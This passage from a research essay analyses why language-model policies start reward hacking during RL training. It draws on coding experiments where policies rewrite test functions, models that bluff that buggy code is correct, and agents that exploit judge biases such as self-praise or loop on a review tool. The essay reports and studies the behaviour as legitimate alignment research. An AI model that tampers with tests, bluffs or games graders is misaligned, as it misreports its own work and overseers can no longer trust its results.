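The dataset could provide more direct evidence. Deng and colleagues also count a rollout as a hack if its program is correct but comes with a test function weaker than the real tests. A policy that hacks only after failing to find a solution should rarely produce such rollouts. If they became common as hacking spread, the policy would be tampering with tests unnecessarily. Their onset figures combine these rollouts with hacks that cover up a wrong program.

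Varying the KL coefficient is less useful, because even at the stronger setting of 0.01, going from using a hack once in a million attempts to using it every time would add a penalty of only about 0.14, while passing earns 3 points.

### Shortfall or relative advantage

Many of these results fit two explanations. The policy may start hacking because it falls short and searches for an alternative. Or it may find a hack by chance, which GRPO then strongly reinforces because the rest of the group failed. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a lone success gets this extra reinforcement whether or not it came from sound reasoning, and that clipping hardly reduces it.

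GRPO's updates don't depend on whether a reward meets a fixed standard. Suppose Wu and Tang had added 3 points to every rollout's reward, so that a program that compiled but failed its tests earned 3.5 instead of 0.5. Each group's average would also rise by 3 and its spread would stay the same, so every advantage would be unchanged. GRPO would make the same updates, and hacking would start at the same step. But a chooser that wanted at least 3 points would now accept a program that failed its tests.

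The training process therefore has no fixed aspiration level for reward. If falling short triggers a search, the policy itself must recognise during the task that its solution is inadequate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers some evidence that trained models do this. It tested five models on games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi that contained deliberate loopholes, and made each game harder in five stages. In most cases, the models hacked more often as difficulty rose. No training took place, so gradient updates during the experiment can't have caused the increase. But a model may hack less in an easy game because it wins before it finds the loophole, and earlier training may have taught it to look for loopholes in hard tasks.

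Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested what happens when a dishonest answer always earns a reward and an honest one earns a larger reward but sometimes fails. In their coding task, the model judged whether a Python function was correct. Calling it correct always earned a reward b, even if the function was buggy. Calling it buggy earned a larger reward r, but only if the model supplied an input that made the function fail. If the model finds such an input for a buggy function with probability p, the honest answer earns pr on average. They predicted that the model would stay honest if pr was greater than b.

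Phi-3.5-mini and a coding version of Qwen2.5-3B both ended up bluffing when pr was 0.95 times b, and both remained honest when pr was twice b. Each model was run once at each ratio. A satisficer could also behave this way if its standard was low enough to accept the bluff's payoff in the first case and too high to accept it in the second.

Their experiments with logic puzzles make that explanation less likely. They tested two versions of one model, with r at 1.39 times b for both. The original version gave a valid honest answer in 66% of its attempts, so pr was 0.92 times b. Extra training raised the other version's rate to 77%, and pr to 1.07 times b. After 160 steps, three runs of the original were 20–47% honest, while three runs of the improved version were 78–82% honest. The bluff's reward was the same in both cases, so a policy with a fixed standard should have accepted the bluff in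 both or rejected it in both. However, that reward was above the average for an honest answer in the original version and below it in the improved one. The extra training had also settled the model's behaviour on puzzles where the bluff's verdict was right, which may have contributed to the difference in honesty.

Bottman and Oblomkov also found that honest work could recover from a poor start if it improved quickly enough. When pr began at 0.95 times b on easier logic puzzles, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to 68–85%. In four control runs, honest answers earned r at random, so better answers earned nothing extra. The average payoff started the same, but honesty collapsed in all four. In the middle phase of Wu and Tang's runs, honest solutions may similarly have improved too slowly to prevail on hard problems but, in Phi's case, quickly enough on easier ones. The comparison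 is loose, because Bottman and Oblomkov's version of GRPO didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation.

Training a policy on tasks it has mastered, with a more rewarding hack available, would show whether it hacks because its reward falls short or because the hack earns more than the intended solution. Prime Intellect ran a similar experiment with a writing task. Llama-3.2-1B had to follow rules on things like sentence length, and received a hidden bonus for including the word "silver". Prime Intellect made the visible task easier or harder by changing how it scored rule-following.

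| Scoring of the visible rules | Visible reward | Step at which half the responses earned the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Must satisfy every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

A search set off by failure explains the first row but not the next two. The policies in those two rows had perfect visible scores from the start, yet they adopted the word sooner than the policies that were still improving. Their total reward could still rise by the amount of the bonus, which might count as falling short, but the policies with lower visible scores fell even further short and took longer. Some of the differences between these figures are small enough to be due to chance. A model can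 also use the word "silver" while following the rules, so using it doesn't replace honest work the way rewriting a test does.

The missing control is a coding version of this experiment. Researchers could take LeetCode problems that a model solves in nearly every rollout, let the model edit the test function, and give 5 points for successfully rewriting it and 3.5 for a correct program. Fine-tuning the model beforehand to hack in about 1% of rollouts would put at least one hack in about 15% of groups of 16. Hacking should then stay near 1% if it requires a shortfall in reward, but spread in most runs if relative advantage is enough. A second set of runs that gave 3.5 points for either result would show how much hacking grows when it earns nothing extra.

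### Small models and planted loopholes

The models in the three main studies have at most about eight billion parameters, and the researchers left the loopholes open on purpose. Wu and Tang chose models from late 2024 because reinforcement learning with automatic checks was not yet a standard part of training. This makes it more likely that the hacking came from their own training runs, but current models start with much more training with graders. When Wu and Tang repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which had already had such training, the models hacked on 79% and 75% of held-out problems, respectively.

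In nearly all of these runs, the same trick also worked on every problem, so a model that learned a hack on one problem could use it on the rest. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a more varied collection of about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack these problems very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. The researchers suspect that Qwen3 models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another, and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models do so more easily.

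Hacking that starts at step 25 or step 100 may therefore reflect a single trick that worked on every task. Where each task has its own loophole, the policy has to transfer a hack between less similar problems or find it again, so hacking could start much later even if training favours it just as strongly.

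## Evidence from learned judges, reward models and composite scores

In most of the coding experiments, a hack earned no more reward than a correct program, so a policy that reliably solved a problem had nothing to gain by cheating on it. But many tasks have no answer key or test suite, so developers use a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer, or ask a language model to judge the answers. Both methods can give a good answer a slightly higher score for some irrelevant feature, and so can a composite reward, which adds up several scores. A policy can therefore keep raising its reward after its work has stopped improving.

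### Reward models and the peak in true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and then trained policies to score well on the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its proxy score kept rising, while its gold score rose and then fell.

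For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

true reward = d × (a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy model. The starting policy scores 0. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ln d = a/b − 1. The decline after it is slow at first. At twice the peak's KL divergence, the policy has lost only 8% of what it had gained, but at four times it has lost 39%, and at about 7.4 times it is back where it started.

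The formula relates true reward to distance, not to training time. A policy that moves slowly may take thousands of steps to pass the peak, and its true reward would then fall late in training only because it moved slowly.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. At a given divergence, penalised policies reached a higher proxy score but not a measurably higher gold score. The penalty worked much like stopping the run earlier, although they warned that this might depend on their training settings. For the balance-of-pressures view, this means that a penalty may well determine where a policy settles, but stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence would give about the same quality.

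The decline can also be abrupt. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained networks of different sizes to control a car joining a busy motorway in a traffic simulation. The proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars, and the true reward depended on how long journeys took. Smaller networks learned to merge. Larger ones learned to stop on the slip road, because merging slows the more numerous cars already on the motorway. Stopping raised the average speed but left the car stuck. Someone who saw only the smaller networks might have concluded that they were satisficing, when they had not found the higher-scoring alternative.

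Similar curves appear when a language model judges answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. In one run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions reached its highest true score on a separate medical test, 31.2%, at about step 240. By step 600 its true score had fallen while its proxy score on the same test had risen to 72%, widening the gap between them from 29 points to 44. The true score of a policy trained on science questions fell much further.

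| | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Highest true score in 600 steps | 31.2% | 67.5% |
| Average true score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Average training reward, steps 400–600 | 98.0% | 94.8% |

The last row comes closest to showing what happens when training reward is almost at its maximum. The medical policy's training reward averaged 98%, so at most a fifth of its answers can have scored below 90%. A satisficer with a fixed standard of 90% would have had little reason to change, yet this policy's proxy score on the separate test kept rising. Continued optimization pressure explains the rise more easily than a fixed standard does, because GRPO magnifies small differences between graded scores.

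The two scores can also diverge for reasons unrelated to how long a policy trains. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescored a policy's answers with a panel of three stronger models, using the same rubrics, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. Training with weak judges produced large gains that the panel did not confirm, and the exploitation grew over training. In many of the errors, the training judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. The paper also found that even strong judges with a rubric sometimes preferred answers that judges without one considered worse overall, a problem that a better judge could not fix.

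Engineers have tried changing the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step, so that exploiting a flaw in any one criterion earns reward less reliably. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training.

### A judge with a planted bias

In ordinary training runs, nobody knows exactly which flaws a judge has. CHERRL, the training environment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gets around this by adding a known one. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. A second copy of the model checks for a single irrelevant feature, and

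reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

A mediocre answer with a clean score of 0.5 therefore gets the same reward with the feature as a perfect answer gets without it, and adding the feature to a perfect answer can still raise its reward by 0.5. Two of the researchers checked the clean scores by grading answers from 24 training steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

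The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, HealthBench (medical questions) and VerInstruct (instruction following). They planted four preferences: for particular words, for a polite or reassuring tone, for a rigid three-part format and for self-praise, such as a postscript declaring that the answer meets every requirement. They dated the onset of hacking to when the reward exceeded the clean score by a minimum margin, set between 0.08 and 0.12, and the feature appeared in a minimum share of the highest-scoring answers, set between 15% and 30%. They tried twelve combinations of these thresholds, and the table gives the most common result.

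| Planted preference | Dataset | Odds ratio | Onset step | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| Polite tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
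| Polite tone | VerInstruct | – | No hacking | – |
| Three-part format | HealthBench | – | No hacking | – |

The odds ratio compares the odds of the feature appearing in good answers with its odds in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If the feature appears in 20% of good answers and 32% of poor ones, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and their ratio is 0.53. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more typical of poor answers. Features with lower ratios generally took longer to catch on, and the rank correlation between ratio and onset across the six runs is −0.83.

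The researchers conclude that a bias is easier to discover when it goes along with good work. This is plausible, but it may not be the main cause of a 400-step delay. Suppose half of all answers are good, good answers have a clean score of 0.8 and the others 0.3, and the feature appears at the rates in the example above. Answers with the feature then have a clean score about 0.08 lower on average, but they still score 0.42 higher once the bonus is added. The push towards the feature is therefore only slightly weaker than it would be at a ratio of 1. How often the policy used each feature at the start may matter more. The researchers suggest that rarity explains the two runs without hacking, in which the reward and the clean score stayed fairly close together throughout.

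Both runs gave null results. The policy did not learn to earn the planted bonus, although it was available on every prompt and would have added 0.5 to any answer. This fits a satisficer whose clean score was already good enough, but it fits equally well with a policy that almost never sampled the feature that earned the bonus. Making that feature more common before training would separate the two explanations.

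### Growth after onset

Once hacking began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every run except the one with the three-part format. The researchers attribute this exception to the format's difficulty. When they asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded 66% of the time with the three-part format and 95–100% of the time with the others.

They also varied the size of the bonus for two of the preferences. The table shows when hacking began and how many steps the feature took to rise from 20% of answers to a higher share.

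| Bonus | Particular words, onset | From 20% to 60% | Three-part format, onset | From 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 29 steps | 316 | 140 steps |
| 0.5 | 91 | 18 steps | 301 | 140 steps |
| 1.0 | 70 | 20 steps | 262 | 143 steps |

A larger bonus made onset earlier in both cases but had little consistent effect on the speed of growth. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may partly explain this. If clean scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2 and half of the answers earn the bonus, the gap in advantage between answers with and without it is 1.20 for a bonus of 0.3 and 1.86 for a bonus of 1.0, so more than tripling the bonus widens the gap by only about half.

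It is harder to establish whether the two latest onsets, at steps 460 and 478, came after a plateau. The researchers describe the clean score as falling or levelling off once hacking is under way, while the total reward keeps climbing. That description doesn't include a plateau before the onset, so these can't be counted as cases in which a policy settled and then began to hack.

The effect on real ability also varied. The next table shows HealthBench scores for the policies trained on HealthBench, and IFBench scores for those trained on VerInstruct. IFBench is another test of instruction following.

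| Planted preference | HealthBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| None | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Particular words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Polite tone | 43.2 | – |
| Three-part format | – | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

On HealthBench, two of the three policies that hacked still scored slightly higher than the untrained model, but because of hacking they missed most of the improvement that training with an unbiased judge would have brought. True reward may therefore not always fall below its starting level, although Gao and colleagues' formula implies that it eventually will. These runs may have ended too early to show such a fall. Self-praise did the most damage in both columns even though it began last.

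It would have been hard to tell when the hacking began, even with the reward curve. The researchers gave a language model three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and asked it to look for hacking one step at a time. It missed hacking in three of the six runs, and also missed three when shown the training scores. An agent that could compare early and late outputs and run its own calculations found hacking in all six, and its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average.

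### A search agent with five scores

Verma's search agent, whose accuracy fell while its training score stayed high, had a composite reward. The agent earned up to 1 for the overlap between its answer and the correct one, plus a grounding bonus for using words that appeared in the passages it had retrieved. It lost points for using tools too often, repeating searches and making malformed tool calls. Every component counted toward the reward even when the answer was wrong.

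Verma's timeline is less tidy than the headline figures suggest.

| Step | Training score | Accuracy on held-out questions | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapse | Poor | Answers became very long or were cut off |
| 1,416 | Collapse again | Poor | Maximum length had been doubled |

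Elsewhere Verma writes that the score held at 0.50 while accuracy fell, but the timeline shows the score still rising at step 500. Accuracy began to fall at some point in the next 500 steps, and the table doesn't show that the score had levelled off first. Verma also says the agent learned to search a lot and to produce answers that looked well supported, but at step 1,000 it ran only about one search per question. That fits better with an agent that ran a single search and copied a phrase from the results, which would do well on grounding and avoid most of the penalties.

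The strength of the evidence from this fall depends on the number of test questions. Verma chose some checkpoints in this project using about 36 questions from each dataset, and later found that their scores were 7 to 11 points lower with 500 questions each. For an average over six datasets, a drop of 6.9 points is about 1.7 standard errors with 36 questions per dataset and more than six with 500. The evidence also comes from only one project, and Verma changed a good deal between versions.

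A second project gives some reason to doubt that the composite reward was the only cause. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a search agent trained only on whether the final answer was correct. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of questions on which it recorded no search rose from 0.5% to 100%. Its accuracy on 1,000 fixed questions fell from 26.0% to 21.8%, then to 19.2% at step 500, which is very close to Verma's figures. Over the same period, the share of questions for which it gave any answer rose from about half to nearly all. The agent may have learned that it gets no reward for an unfinished search but is sometimes rewarded for a guess.

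This agent literally stopped searching, but not as a satisficer would, because its results were getting worse.

### A plateau produced by hacking

*Learning to Present* (2026) shows the order of events more clearly. An agent made slide presentations with a set of tools and received a reward of 0.01 for each successful step. One tool, which reviewed the slides without changing them, always reported success. Training produced a usable agent at step 200. After that, the agent called the review tool more and more often, until it did little else.

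The average reward per step rose from about −0.95 early in the run to −0.24 around step 325, when the collapse was already under way. From step 400 it stayed around −0.1. The curve flattened after the hack because the agent had settled into the loop. Someone who saw only the reward curve could easily have concluded that the policy had learned the task and was satisficing.

The run had no KL penalty, so a trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the reference policy can't explain where the agent settled. The agent looks more like the saturated policy described earlier, and lowering the reward for using the review tool would test this. *Learning to Present* similarly recommends that future designs include a penalty or diminishing returns for using tools that only provide information.

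### What composite rewards leave to gain

In these composite rewards, the smaller components gain influence when performance on the main task levels off. When the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, correctness no longer distinguishes them, so training reinforces the rollouts that score higher on any remaining bonus.

Verma's remedy was to multiply the behavioural scores by a gate that depends on correctness. The gate is F × 1/(1 + e<sup>−F</sup>), where F is the overlap with the correct answer. It is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an overlap of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The table below compares both designs on an invented example. In each group of 16 rollouts, half earn a behavioural bonus of 0.1, spread evenly over right and wrong answers. The figures are the resulting gaps in advantage between rollouts with and without the bonus.

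| Answers in the group | Bonus simply added | Bonus gated by correctness |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 2.00 | 0 |
| Half right, half wrong | 0.20 | 0.14 among right answers, 0 among wrong ones |
| All right | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When the answers are mixed, being right matters about ten times as much as the bonus. When they are all wrong, an ungated bonus drives the update at full strength. Verma's agent answered at most about a quarter of the held-out questions correctly, so its training probably included many groups like those in the first row, apart from differences in partial credit. The gate stops the bonus from driving updates in those groups, which fits Verma's report that the hacking stopped once the gate was added.

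In the last row, the gate gives no protection. Once the policy always answers correctly, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the gate's reduction, so the bonus again receives the full update. Without that division the gap would be 0.073, which is small but still the only reward left to gain. The designer wants this if the behavioural score measures something worthwhile, but if the score has a flaw, training will push a policy that has mastered the task to exploit it.

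Verma's comparisons support using the gate but don't completely isolate its effect. A version without the gate survived but then declined. A version without the extra scores, rewarded only for correctness, made excessive tool calls and collapsed by about step 600. Verma suggests that several different scores are less likely to stop providing a gradient all at once.

Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *ViCo*, use a stricter gate when they generate practice examples for a model that redraws academic charts. The model lists what is wrong with its last attempt and then rewrites the code. The score is

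fidelity × (1 + 0.2 × consistency),

where fidelity measures how closely the new chart matches the original and consistency measures how well the code follows the model's own list. The score is zero if the code fails to run or consistency is below 0.8. Raising consistency from 0.8 to 1.0 therefore adds only about 3% to the score, whereas raising fidelity from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 12.5%. A model could still exploit errors in the fidelity measure, but it can't make up for a poor chart by following its list perfectly. In the reinforcement learning stage that comes afterwards, Duan and colleagues reward the match between the final chart and the original.

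### Which view fits

Drift is the easiest view to reject. In six of the eight CHERRL runs, the policy ended up with the feature that its own judge rewarded, and random changes would not have produced that match.

The balance-of-pressures view remains largely untested. It predicts that the final rate of hacking rises with the size of the bonus and falls with the strength of the KL penalty. The experiments with different bonuses in CHERRL measured how early and how quickly a feature spread, up to 60% of answers, but a faster start could lead to any final rate.

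In CHERRL, features that accompany good answers usually spread first. This is the order we would expect if training reinforces whatever appears in high-scoring rollouts. The satisficing view doesn't easily explain it, because if search begins when results fall short, there is no obvious reason for this order. A satisficer could still produce the rising curves, but only if its standard rose along with its reward.

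None of these cases shows a policy whose training reward levelled off and stayed level before it began to hack. In most of them, reward was still rising when true performance began to fall, and hacking may be why reward kept rising. The medical policy in *Rubric Dropout* had very little room left to increase its training reward, but its true score peaked at step 240, well before the period in which its training reward averaged 98%.

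CHERRL's records could provide a better test because they keep the clean score and the bonus separate for every answer. Researchers could split the prompts by whether the policy already had a high clean score on them, then compare when the planted feature spread in each group. A satisficer with a fixed standard should adopt the feature mainly where its clean score was low. Continued pressure should spread the feature on both kinds of prompt, perhaps faster where clean scores were already high, because those scores differ less and the bonus makes up more of the difference between rollouts. Training a separate policy on each kind of prompt would keep behavior learned on one kind from carrying over to the other.
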